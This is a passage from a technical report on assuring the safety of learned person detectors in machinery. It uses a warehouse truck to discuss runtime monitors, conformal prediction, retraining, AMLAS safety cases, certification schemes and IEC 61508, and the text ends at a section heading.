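The last column serves as a baseline for chance, because a monitor that rejected 41% of images at random would catch about 41% of the errors. The ODD monitor and the unfamiliar-input monitor barely beat chance. Only the monitor of internal features did clearly better, catching about twice as many errors as random rejection would. When the researchers added mild artificial noise to the images, it lost this advantage and caught 12% of the errors. The unfamiliar-input monitor caught all of them, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such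 monitors still reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that an unfamiliar object is not necessarily unsafe. It also warns that an unfamiliar object can share its shape or texture with a familiar one. The monitor could stop the truck for a harmless purple forklift and miss a kneeling worker who resembles a carton.

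Predicting the detector's misses directly may work better. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor on labelled images in which a detector had missed people. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a separate, general-purpose image model. On everyday photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. Three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs raised the figure only to about 65%. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor's gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%.

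There is less evidence from industry. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a project for Hitachi in which a learned controller moved a robot arm while a person entered its workspace. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each protective measure improved safety, and using all of them together worked best. The measures also intervened in some scenarios that the controller would have completed safely. The institute considered the lost productivity acceptable, but the task was simplified and the person was simulated.

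### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

A detector's confidence score of 0.8 does not mean that it is right 80% of the time. Conformal prediction uses a separate set of labelled examples, the calibration set, to turn such scores into predictions with a guaranteed error rate. A related method, conformal risk control, can set the score above which a detector reports a person. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, choose the highest threshold that satisfies:

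[*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)] × (average share of objects missed) + 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

Here *n* is the number of calibration images and *α* is the permitted miss rate. The last term before the inequality sign allows for the next image as if the detector would miss everything in it. With one person per image, the condition becomes:

(people missed + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With 299 encounters and a permitted rate of 1%, the detector may miss at most two people. The truck's limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999 calibration encounters without a miss. That is a third of the 29,956 encounters in the earlier calculation, but the guarantee is weaker. It limits the average miss rate over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and does not give 95% confidence that the limit holds for the set actually drawn. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) repeats the common advice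 to use about 1,000 examples per class, which is far too few for this purpose.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. This does not hold if all the new images come from a month when half the lamps were failing. Taylor and colleagues calibrated a detector's threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. At night it missed between 28% and 36%. Calibrating separately for each night-time condition restored the 20% limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The truck would also need a way to detect which condition it was in.

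*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that a change in frequencies is enough to break the conformal guarantee, and recommends a new calibration set for each setting. Conformal methods are therefore a disciplined way to set a threshold at a known site, but they do not detect that the site has changed.

*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), an early railway application, used these methods on signal detectors, enlarging the predicted boxes until they covered enough of the real signals. Taylor and colleagues note that two of the three detectors could not reach the target, because there is no box to enlarge when a detector finds nothing.

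### Unnecessary stops and disabled monitors

An alarm must trigger a response that is safer than continuing. Stopping is the obvious response, but a hard stop can throw a load off the truck. Slowing to 0.5 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 3 m to less than 0.4 m, and may be enough if the laser scanner is still working.

Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one frame in 1,000, a false-alarm rate fifty times lower than in Zimmermann and colleagues' test. The camera takes ten frames a second and a shift lasts eight hours:

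10 × 3,600 × 8 = 288,000 frames per shift

288,000 × 0.001 = 288 unnecessary stops per shift

The truck stops for nothing every 100 seconds. If each stop costs 15 seconds, the warehouse loses 72 minutes per shift.

The useful alarms are much rarer. At the dim warehouse, the detector misses about two of the 160 people the truck meets in a shift, and nearly everyone it misses steps aside. It misses someone in a dangerous encounter about once in 1,000 shifts. Even a monitor that caught every such miss would stop the truck unnecessarily roughly 290,000 times for each injury it prevented, and most workers would never see it prevent one. A supervisor with a lorry to load will raise the threshold or switch the monitor off, even though the safety case still relies on it.

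To limit unnecessary stops to two per shift, the monitor can wrongly flag at most one frame in 144,000. The developer could have the truck stop only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, this would cut the 288 stops per shift to one in about 3,500 shifts. But neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms tend to repeat. If each one has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, the rule only cuts the stops from 144 per shift to 36. Waiting for the third alarm also lets the truck travel another 0.4 m, which comes out of its 1 m safety margin.

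*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a more principled monitor, which accumulates evidence and limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole episode. For the truck, an episode could be a shift. Accumulating evidence takes time, so the monitor is better suited to detecting a slowly failing lamp than a worker who kneels in the aisle for three seconds.

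### Evidence for the monitor itself

A learned monitor has the same weakness as the detector. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that such monitors depend on representative data. If the detector's training images contain no kneeling workers, the monitor's probably contain none either, and the assessor has to question both learned components.

One answer is to use monitors that need no training data, such as the light sensor. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes a railway system in which a small deterministic program looks for the expected contours of a detected sign and rejects the detection if they are absent. This guards against false detections, and the system relies on a separate formal model to catch missed signs. A similar program on the truck could reduce false stops but would not find a person the detector had missed.

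A monitor can be useful even if the developer claims little for it. If it flags five out of five independent misses, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it catches more than half of misses. To claim 90% with the same confidence, the developer needs 29 misses, all flagged. Misses are hard to collect because a good detector produces few of them. Collecting 29 takes about 2,300 encounters at a miss rate of 1.24%, and about 290,000 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Staged scenes can supply more misses, but the result then applies only to scenes of that kind.

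Hodge and colleagues found only limited work on verifying detectors of unfamiliar inputs in safety-critical fields. For now, it is sensible to give safety credit to rule-based checks and to use learned monitors mainly to pick out images for human review. A developer who has measured how many of the model's misses a learned monitor catches at the site can claim more credit for it.

### Periodic re-tests and changes that reopen certification

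A statistical comparison of old and new images can show that the site has changed, but it is a poor guide to how much the change has weakened the conformal guarantee. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of cases in which the guarantee held fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the measured size of the shift had almost no correlation with the size of the drop.

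The developer therefore needs fresh labels. The images should come from random times and from fixed cameras, not from the truck's own log. A quarterly sample of 300 encounters has a 95% chance of exposing a miss rate that has risen to 1%. If the rate has risen to 1 in 1,000, ten times the permitted level, the chance is only 26%. Detecting the smaller rise reliably requires pooling results over many months or trucks.

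Some changes should trigger a test before the next quarterly one. The customer has to report these changes, so the contract should name the person responsible for doing so.

| Change | How the developer learns of it | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| New lamps within the ODD's light levels | Notice from the maintenance team | Labelled sample under the new lamps, whose colour or flicker may differ |
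| New workwear | Notice from the purchasing department | Staged test before anyone wears it in the aisles |
| Identical replacement camera | Maintenance record | Check of alignment, exposure and reference images |
| Different camera model | Version check when the truck starts | Reopen certification |
| Season | Calendar | Re-test in each season of the first year |
| New product line | Notice from the warehouse manager | Staged test with people beside the new goods |
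| Higher truck speed | Locked setting in the controller | Reopen certification |

Hodge and colleagues advise that a lasting shift in the data may require retraining, a revised ODD and new safety documents, which takes the developer back to the system specification. Doing this for every new lamp would be excessive. A reasonable rule is to reopen certification when a change takes the truck outside its ODD, replaces the model or the type of camera, or alters what counts as a correct answer. For other changes, a test is enough if the truck passes it.

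### What retraining invalidates

Retraining produces a new model, which can have new faults even if its average results are better. Suppose that, in the same 1,000 encounters, the old model misses 12 people and the new one misses eight. If the old model detected five of those eight, the update has created five new failures, and someone should examine each one.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
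| Hazard analysis and ODD | Reuse, unless the problem that led to retraining revealed a gap |
| Old images, labels and origin records | Reuse, if they still match the site |
| Coverage figures | Recalculate with the new images |
| Miss rates and robustness checks | Repeat, with encounters that played no part in the retraining |
| Monitors that use the model's features or confidence | Set the thresholds again and re-test |
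| Light sensor and other rule-based checks | Reuse |
| Hardware evidence | Reuse, if the processor and the timing are unchanged |

The update itself can also go wrong. TR 5469 mentions the need to know when an update is safe to install and to detect a failed one. It also recommends that developers consider update procedures from the earliest stages of design. The truck should install a new model only while parked, and keep the old one so it can switch back.

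### Change plans agreed in advance

If every retraining meant a full reassessment, developers would have a reason to leave known weaknesses alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of medical devices an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. Under this guidance, the method section covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The agency reviews the plan with the original application, and changes that follow the plan don't need a new application.

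*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports on an update of this kind to Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original targets on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. It also had to do no worse than the old version within subgroups of patients. However, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* emphasises that a plan does not permit unrestricted replacement of the model or new uses.

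Few manufacturers have used the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. The researchers could not identify the barriers to adoption.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider defined at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. Since the Act's technical obligations no longer apply directly to machinery, the truck's developer would have to agree on a plan with the assessor. The plan could allow the developer to retrain the same network design with more images from the same camera, for conditions already in the ODD. It would exclude a new camera, a higher speed or a wider ODD. Each update would have to meet fixed limits for every dangerous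 condition and then run on one truck before the others receive it, and the assessor would audit the records.

Such a plan is much more practical if the truck also has a laser scanner. The full test for a detector that works alone would take one truck about 187 shifts for every new version. With a scanner, 29 staged encounters are enough, and a developer could repeat them after each retraining.

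## Building the safety case and assessing it

When the truck is ready for release, its developer has a hazard analysis, an ODD, several datasets, coverage counts, test results and a monitoring plan. An assessor cannot tell from these separate files whether the truck is safe. The safety case joins them into one argument, in which the developer makes a claim about the truck's safety, gives reasons and links each reason to evidence.

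Many developers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of boxes and arrows. They put the main claim at the top and split it into smaller claims until a test report or other record can support each one directly. Other boxes hold assumptions and context, such as the description of the warehouse.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method, gives developers a GSN diagram with blanks to fill in for each stage. Developers work through the stages alongside ordinary development and return to earlier stages whenever a later one exposes a problem.

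| Stage | What the developer does | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out what the whole system's safety requires of the learned component | Find anyone in the truck's path by the time they are 4 m away |
| 2. Requirements | Turns this into measurable requirements for the model | A maximum miss rate that also holds for each posture and light level |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | At least 300 test images of people kneeling in poor light |
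| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, chooses one and logs the reasons | A note explaining why one detector beat another |
| 5. Verification | Has the model tested on data hidden from its developers | Difficult scenes staged by a separate team |
| 6. Deployment | Checks that the model still works in the machine, and plans its monitoring | Tests repeated on the truck's own processor |

Stage 2 is easy to get wrong. In the 2025 journal version, Paterson and colleagues use a car's stop-sign detector as an example. The detector must find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 m, raise false alarms in fewer than 1% of frames and place signs to within 1.2 m. They combine all three into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. But a model could reach 0.90 while finding fewer than 95% of the signs. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to justify the threshold, but keeping the three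 limits separate would be safer.

The main change since the 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues is in stage 6. The older version focuses on integrating the model and logging its erroneous behaviour. In the newer one, developers first list their assumptions about the processor, software libraries and inputs, then check the real machine against the list. For example, the truck's processor may need a compressed copy of the model. Compression can reduce accuracy, so test results from the developer's workstation would not be enough.

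The 2025 version also distinguishes online monitoring, which checks performance during use, from offline monitoring, which looks for reasons to change the requirements. Paterson and colleagues mention a prostate-cancer system with a hazard that was discovered only after deployment. The system could diagnose correctly but mark too little of the tissue, and this discovery reopened the hazard analysis.

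### How the data stage justifies "sufficient"

The top claim of the data stage is that the data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient. It splits into two:

- The data requirements are good enough to make a satisfactory model possible.
- The data meets those requirements.

The first claim rests on the justification report, which typically draws on expert review and statistical analysis. The second splits again into relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and each needs its own validation results. The data generation log provides the context. To show relevance, the developer has to examine how the samples differ from what the system will encounter where it is used. To show completeness, the developer searches systematically for missing combinations. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion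 make 16,856 combinations. Where the data falls short of a requirement, the developer must explain why this is acceptable.

Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model. In their diagrams, the claim that the model meets its safety requirements therefore rests on verification results. A separate argument about the data raises or lowers confidence in those results, but good data cannot make up for a failed test. AMLAS does not specify how far weak data should lower an assessor's confidence in a test that the model passed.

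The stop-sign example shows how much room for judgment remains. The last column contains objections that an assessor could raise.

| Data requirement | Support offered | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Images resemble those from the car's camera | A different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | Nothing about its height, angle or exposure |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | German images, after removal of signs that do not apply in the UK | Removing German signs does not add British ones |
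| Boxes contain the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained annotators and random checks | No error rate |
| Equal numbers of every sign in the highway code | Rare wildlife signs merged into one class, and surplus speed signs dropped | Merging classes changes the requirement instead of meeting it |
| Every viable combination of six conditions, such as rain and glare | Synthetic images added because too few showed heavy rain | No evidence that the synthetic rain is realistic |

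The example is illustrative, and a real safety case would need more detail. But Paterson and colleagues list the justification of the four data properties "from a safety perspective" as an open question. AMLAS is therefore a good guide to which records a developer needs and where they belong in the argument, but the amount of data has to come from calculations like those for the truck's miss rate.

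### A short argument for the truck

Suppose again that the truck has both the detector and the laser scanner, and that the scanner misses ten people in dangerous encounters per million hours, as before. The permitted rate is one dangerous failure per million hours, and the developer reserves half of this allowance for hardware faults. The detector may then miss at most 5% of the people the scanner misses. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs 59 such encounters without a miss by the detector, compared with 29 if the detector could use the whole allowance.

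| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| **Top claim:** in this warehouse, at up to 2 m/s, the truck's stopping function fails dangerously no more than once in a million hours | All the claims below |
| The hazard analysis and ODD include the conditions that could lead to an injury | HAZOP records, comparison of the ODD with site recordings, supervised trial |
| **Data claim:** the training and test data resemble the warehouse in the respects that affect safety | Data requirements with reasons, collection and labelling records, coverage counts, survey of encounters |
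| The frozen model misses at most 5% of the people the scanner misses | 59 staged encounters without a miss |
| The scanner fails in at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous encounters | Supplier's test data and measurements on site |
| Hardware faults add at most half a dangerous failure per million hours | Failure-rate calculation |
| The claims stay true in use | Light sensor, version check, quarterly samples, customer's duty to report changes |

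The staged encounters are the weakest part of the safety case, because the developer can stage only the scanner failures that somebody has thought of. Suppose that in a fifth of real scanner failures, a pallet also hides the person from the camera, and the detector misses half of those people. It would then miss 10% of the people the scanner misses, which uses up the whole allowance and leaves nothing for the hardware. If the staged encounters included no pallets, the detector could still pass with 59 out of 59.

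Real scanner failures would be better evidence, but they are rare. If the scanner fails as often in ordinary encounters as in dangerous ones, it fails about once every 50 hours, and collecting 59 failures would take nearly 3,000 hours. A practical compromise is to record the first ten with fixed cameras and check that the staged scenes include every kind of failure recorded.

### SMIRK, a complete safety case in a simulator

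SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system for cars, is the most detailed public example of AMLAS in use. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022) believe their work is the first comprehensive use of the method by people who did not develop it. SMIRK runs only in a simulator. When the simulated radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a learned detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second learned model then rejects unfamiliar images, and hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes.

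The ODD is deliberately narrow, covering only rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Even so, the method required 34 documents, datasets and other items.

Borg and colleagues generated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes, such as cones, for which the car should not brake. Each of eight simulated people appears in 616 scenes, with different speeds, directions and starting positions. The images and their labels take up about 185 GB. No person appears in more than one dataset:

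| Dataset | People in it |
|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker |

This split prevents the model from scoring well by recognising figures it saw in training. But it leaves the development data without a child or a construction worker, although one requirement is to include every type of pedestrian in the ODD and another is to represent ages fairly. Neither requirement specifies which dataset it applies to, so the collection as a whole can meet both even if the training images do not.

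The data requirements are otherwise fairly precise. Borg and colleagues adapted many of them from earlier work, replacing the word "sufficient" with more specific wording. They also drew up a matrix that links data requirements to safety requirements, but it includes only 19 of the 20 data requirements listed in the text. It omits the requirement for examples both with and without pedestrians. This gap is probably harmless, but an assessor should notice it.

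SMIRK's data is relevant largely because the ODD and the images came from the same source. Borg and colleagues chose the pedestrians in the ODD from the simulator's catalogue rather than from observed traffic, then generated the images from that catalogue. The catalogue contains no girls or female road workers, so the ODD and the data lack them too. This approach is reasonable for a demonstrator but provides no evidence about a real road. Borg and colleagues also warn that simulation particularly limits the validity of the examples without pedestrians. The five geometric shapes used in those examples are a poor substitute for everything that a real car should ignore.

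Socha, Borg and Henriksson conclude that the evidence is sufficient for SMIRK, which is a research demonstrator and not a certified product. Its great advantage is that the safety case and all the training data are public, according to their paper *SMIRK*, so anyone can repeat a coverage count.

### The driverless train

Two papers at the 2025 European Safety and Reliability Conference (ESREL) discuss obstacle detection for driverless trains. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes safe.trAIn, a project that studied a driverless regional train. The project's safety argument starts from a list of 22 known problems with learned components. The team breaks each problem into specific goals, sets a checkable requirement for each goal and assigns the work to a phase of development. The safety claim is that the team has dealt with every problem on the list.

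One of the 22 is insufficient representation in the data. Zeller and Schnitzer consider existing methods adequate for this and for biased data, wrong labels and poorly split datasets. However, some thresholds depend on expert judgment because nobody can clearly determine how the problem affects the safety of the whole train.

The project could not show that it had dealt with four of the problems:

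| Problem | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real data | Any published demonstration that a developer has closed the gap sufficiently |
| Unreliability in rare cases | Ways to find the rare cases in the ODD, and a reliable detector of unfamiliar inputs |
| Uncertainty in the model's outputs | The project did not address it |
| Data drift | Monitoring methods exist, but the project had not applied them to the train |

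At least three of these concern the match between the data and the place of use, so the argument is incomplete where relevance is hardest to show. The project also dismissed concept drift as irrelevant because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. This is reasonable for recognising a person but not for judging when to brake, as the example of the faster truck showed. The project assessed an example safety case of limited scope, but Zeller and Schnitzer report no dataset sizes or certificate.

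Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, take up a proposal to divide the ODD into many small ones. The developer checks that the training data properly represents each small ODD and that the model works in it. For the truck, one small ODD could be "kneeling, dim light, 4 to 8 m". These checks are close to a direct test of relevance, but the work grows as quickly as the number of combinations.

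They also report that safe.trAIn considers failure in 1% of encounters an appropriate target, on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A human driver may be a poor benchmark, since a study they cite found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. Thomas and Conrad expect learned components to reach only low levels of safety integrity on their own, so most safety-critical uses will need additional safeguards.

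### Person detection beside a robot arm

The closest case to the truck comes from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues) describes a detector that stops a robot arm when a person comes near but ignores automated vehicles. The researchers based the ODD partly on standards for body measurements, human movement and industrial environments. They then imitated a production hall in their laboratory, with three ceiling cameras around the arm, and kept adding scenes that typical detectors handled poorly.

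Their case for relevance therefore depends on how closely the laboratory resembles a real hall. They used the images to evaluate detection algorithms and do not describe the images used to train those algorithms.

The detector missed 1,897 (25.2%) of the 7,532 labelled people in the test set's 2,520 frames. The safety target, performance level *b*, is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that combining nine successive frames would meet this target, because 0.2518⁹ is about 4 in a million, which is below 1 in 100,000. They add that this works only if the frames are statistically independent.

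The frames are unlikely to be independent. One of the illustrated failures is a person bending down to tie a shoe, who would stay in nearly the same position for far longer than nine frames. The calculation also compares a probability per group of frames with a limit per hour. At ten frames a second, an hour contains 4,000 separate groups of nine. If a person were near the arm throughout, the expected number of missed groups would be 4,000 × 0.000004 = 0.016 per hour, about 1,600 times the limit, even if the frames were independent. Not every missed group would lead to an injury, but the calculation as it stands cannot support the claim.

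The 25.2% is not a fair estimate of the miss rate in use either, since Kurzidem and colleagues deliberately included difficult cases, such as fully covered people. They add a conventional motion detector to deal with unusual poses. This would help with someone tying a shoe, but perhaps not with someone lying unconscious. They present the work as one round of a longer process and do not report that the system was certified.

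### What the assessor does

An assessor cannot check every image but can check a random sample. If 59 randomly chosen records contain no errors, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all records have errors. The kneeling images need a separate sample, because a general one might include only one or two of them.

The assessor then traces a hazard, such as the truck hitting a kneeling worker, to the posture attribute in the ODD, then to the first data requirement, its images and the test result for those images. Thomas and Conrad explain that nobody can practically trace a model's parameters to individual requirements, so the trace has to bypass the model and link the data directly to the test results.

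Tracing from training images back to requirements can expose a missing hazard. The assessor picks an image, perhaps of someone on a ladder, and asks which requirement it serves. If it serves none, either the image is unnecessary or the hazard analysis has left out people on ladders.

Next, the assessor reruns the coverage count from the original records with a separate program. The assessor should also repeat the count with slightly different limits, for example by moving the border between "dim" and "very dim" from 50 to 45 lux. If many cells become empty, the original result relied on borderline images. The assessor should also count the different people shown, because 300 images of kneeling people don't meet a requirement for 30 people if they show only 22.

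The site visit should include a night shift. The assessor measures the light, checks the height of the camera and confirms that the model file on the truck is the one the developer tested. In two hours in the aisles, the assessor would see about 40 encounters and have only an 18% chance of seeing anyone kneel, so the visit cannot check how often rare conditions occur. It is more useful for finding things that nobody listed, such as workers who push trolleys or take shortcuts through the racking. The assessor can also stage ten scenes of their own, which the developer could not have prepared for.

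These are some common defects and the signs that give them away:

| Defect | How it shows |
|---|---|
| A requirement that no dataset could fail | Words such as "typical" or "representative" without a limit |
| The same people in training and test data | Code numbers that appear in both |
| An ODD written to fit the data | No image lies outside it, and its first version is newer than the images |
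| Second annotator copied the first | Boxes that match to the pixel |
| Test set changed after a bad result | Images removed or added after the first test run |
| Average hides a dangerous condition | No separate result for kneeling people |
| Gap explained away | The reason for accepting it appears only after the developer found the gap |
| Evidence belongs to another model | The installed file differs from the tested one |

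### What the TÜV programmes certify

Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect and certify technical products, will start regular AI certification under common criteria in 2027, according to TÜV-Verband's press release of 26 November 2026, *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) describes three certificates that companies can choose separately. The last column applies them to the truck.

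| Certificate | What the TÜV organisation checks | What the truck's buyer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside high-risk uses | Almost all the evidence for the safety function |
| AI Risk Coverage | How the provider limits the risks of a particular use, based on documents and site inspections | A measured miss rate for the warehouse |
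| AI Assurance | Selected properties as well, such as resistance to unexpected inputs, which it tests | Proof that the tests included every dangerous condition |

These descriptions do not mention a SIL, a permitted failure rate or minimum data coverage. AI Risk Coverage looks most like a safety case assessment, and a thorough inspector could use it to examine data relevance. But the criteria are not final, and the organisations still plan to incorporate lessons from the pilot phase. The pilot partners were a software company, a police force and CoPilot Pflege (*Pflege* means nursing care), so the pilot is weak evidence of how the programme would handle a machine that can injure someone.

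*Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), from the inspection group TÜV AUSTRIA, advertises TRUSTIFAI, a testing and certification service for AI that is already available. Before relying on it, the truck's buyer should ask for the audit catalogue and check whether it requires auditors to examine site data and limit how many people the truck may fail to detect.

Buyers of a learned safety function should check that any certificate covers the model in its conditions of use, and not only the processor or the developer's procedures. This distinction is easy to miss because people trust independent testers. Hesse reports a TÜV survey of 1,009 people in which 55% said they would most trust independent organisations to test the safety of AI, and only 6% trusted the manufacturers to do it.

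### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

A safety case starts with the conclusion that a machine is safe, and the people writing it then look for support. This makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to find evidence for a conclusion and discount evidence against it. A well-drawn diagram can make this worse, because a box with a document attached looks finished even if the document is poor.

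The worked cases may show signs of this. Borg and colleagues included the data requirement that is missing from their matrix partly to pre-empt assessors' questions. Kurzidem and colleagues started from a miss rate of 25% and calculated how many frames would bring it under the limit. The train project removed concept drift from its list on the basis of a single argument about human evolution.

However, an outsider can spot these weaknesses only because the researchers wrote down their reasoning. Kurzidem and colleagues state the condition their calculation needs and describe failures that violate it. Zeller and Schnitzer name the four problems they could not resolve. A list of completed procedures might not have revealed any of this. The criticism is therefore a good reason to change how people write and read safety cases, though it gives little reason to abandon them.

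One remedy is to start with a list of possible problems instead of claims, as the train project did. This forces the team writing the safety case to consider bad news, but Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that the list may be incomplete, and the team can still dismiss an item too easily. Another remedy is a separate verification team, as in AMLAS, which probably works best if its members do not report to the manager who set the release date.

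Thomas and Conrad recommend recording how uncertain each argument is, since many are not simply true or false. For the truck, the developer could mark the staged encounters as the least certain part of the case and spend the next month's budget on them. Putting a percentage on that uncertainty is riskier, because the percentage would be as hard to justify as the prior confidence in a Bayesian test.

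The assessor could also write a one-page argument that the truck *will* injure someone and ask the developer to refute it. For example, the assessor might argue that a loader will kneel behind a pallet in aisle 14, where neither the scanner nor the camera can detect them. The developer would then have to produce evidence about that aisle, because a good average result would not refute the argument.

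None of these works measures whether such remedies lead assessors to reject more unsafe systems. A certification body could find out by planting known defects in copies of a safety case, also giving some assessors the opposing argument, and comparing how many defects each group finds.

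## How a standard could require this evidence alongside hardware and software assurance

IEC 61508 does not require the truck's developer to produce the data evidence in the safety case, or an assessor to ask for it. For learned components, the next edition will rely on TS 22440, which is still in preparation. The writers of TS 22440 have to decide what form a data requirement should take, and they could base it on some of IEC 61508's existing rules for hardware and software.

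### How IEC 61508 combines hardware and software evidence

IEC 61508 limits the SIL of hardware in two ways, by its rate of dangerous failures and by its architecture. The architecture limit depends on how many faults the hardware can tolerate and on its safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are either harmless or caught by a self-test. Suppose the truck's control unit has a single channel and suffers 1,000 failures per billion hours. Of these, 500 are harmless, self-tests catch 450 dangerous ones in time to stop the truck, and 50 are dangerous and go undetected:

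safe failure fraction = (500 + 450) ÷ 1,000 = 95%

undetected dangerous failures = 50 per billion hours = 1 per 20 million hours

The failure rate meets SIL 3, which allows up to one failure per 10 million hours. But under the usual method in the 2010 edition, a single channel of complex electronics with a safe failure fraction between 90% and 99% cannot exceed SIL 2. A second channel would raise that limit to SIL 3.

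This scheme assigns software a systematic capability from 1 to 4 instead of a failure rate. The grade expresses how much confidence the software's development justifies. For each SIL, tables in Part 3 mark each technique as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or having no recommendation. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission to the assessor.

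The lowest result limits the SIL that a safety function can claim. If the truck's software has a systematic capability of 1, the stopping function can claim only SIL 1, however good the hardware is. Designers can combine two elements of capability 1 to reach capability 2 if the elements are sufficiently independent. Two detectors trained on the same images would not be independent enough, because both would probably miss the kneeling worker.

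### What carries over from the software rules

Annex A of the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 goes through the software tables row by row and asks how each technique applies to AI. These are some of the more informative rows:

| Software technique | How it applies to a learned component |
|---|---|
| Coding standards | Suit the program libraries, but are very difficult to apply to the model |
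| Tests that execute every branch of the code | Possible for the code that describes the model, but they reveal less than in ordinary software |
| Limits on module size | Count nodes, layers or connections instead of lines of code |
| Tracing safety requirements to software requirements | Hard where the requirement is "detect all pedestrians", which leaves open whether someone in a wheelchair counts |
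| Probabilistic testing | Applies, with a target probability and a systematic specification of the test set |
| Data recording and analysis | Covers the specification and management of training, validation and test data |
| Impact analysis after a change | Also considers whether the component suits the place where it will work |

Most of the techniques that transfer easily apply to code that stays the same whatever the model has learned. Many other rows mark the technique only as "applicable", which makes the gap look smaller than it is. The annex formally covers only Class I elements, which excludes the truck's trained detector.

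In the 2010 edition, data recording means keeping records of a project's data and decisions. If a standard simply reinterpreted the existing tables, a developer could tick the row for this technique after filing the collection log, without checking whether the log includes any kneeling workers.

For tracing requirements, the annex points to existing sensor standards that define person detection as a set number of pixels or samples returning a value within a stated tolerance. This definition suits a camera system that measures distance, but is less useful for the truck's detector, which has to classify a low brown shape as a carton or a person.

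### Systematic failures or a third kind of evidence

Missing data causes systematic failures, as the example of the kneeling worker showed. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) takes this view and lists four things to control: independence between training and test data, reliability of sensor inputs, bias, and drift. Treating data as part of systematic capability would let developers reuse familiar rules on reviews and changes. For example, the guidance suggests linking the independence of the data to the required risk reduction, much as IEC 61508 specifies assessors with greater independence at higher SILs.

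The objection is that systematic capability mainly measures how carefully somebody developed a component, which doesn't ensure that the data are relevant. A supplier could write every requirement and check every label, but still photograph the wrong kind of warehouse. A relay's supplier can list in advance the limits on where it may work, such as a temperature range, but nobody can list everything about a building that might affect a detector.

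A standard could therefore give data its own grade, and the SIL claim would be the lowest of four results instead of three. Thorough code reviews could then no longer make up for weak data. But suppliers would be tempted to advertise "SIL 2 data" as they now advertise SIL 2 processors, although the same images might suit one site and be useless at another.

A standard should probably classify data faults as systematic but require separate evidence about data, and not accept software evidence in its place. The IET takes a somewhat similar approach. It divides assurance into ten "pillars", one of which is data, and asks developers to show how the pillars interact.

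There are at least four ways to write such a requirement. The sample clauses that follow are invented.

### Tables of techniques graded by SIL

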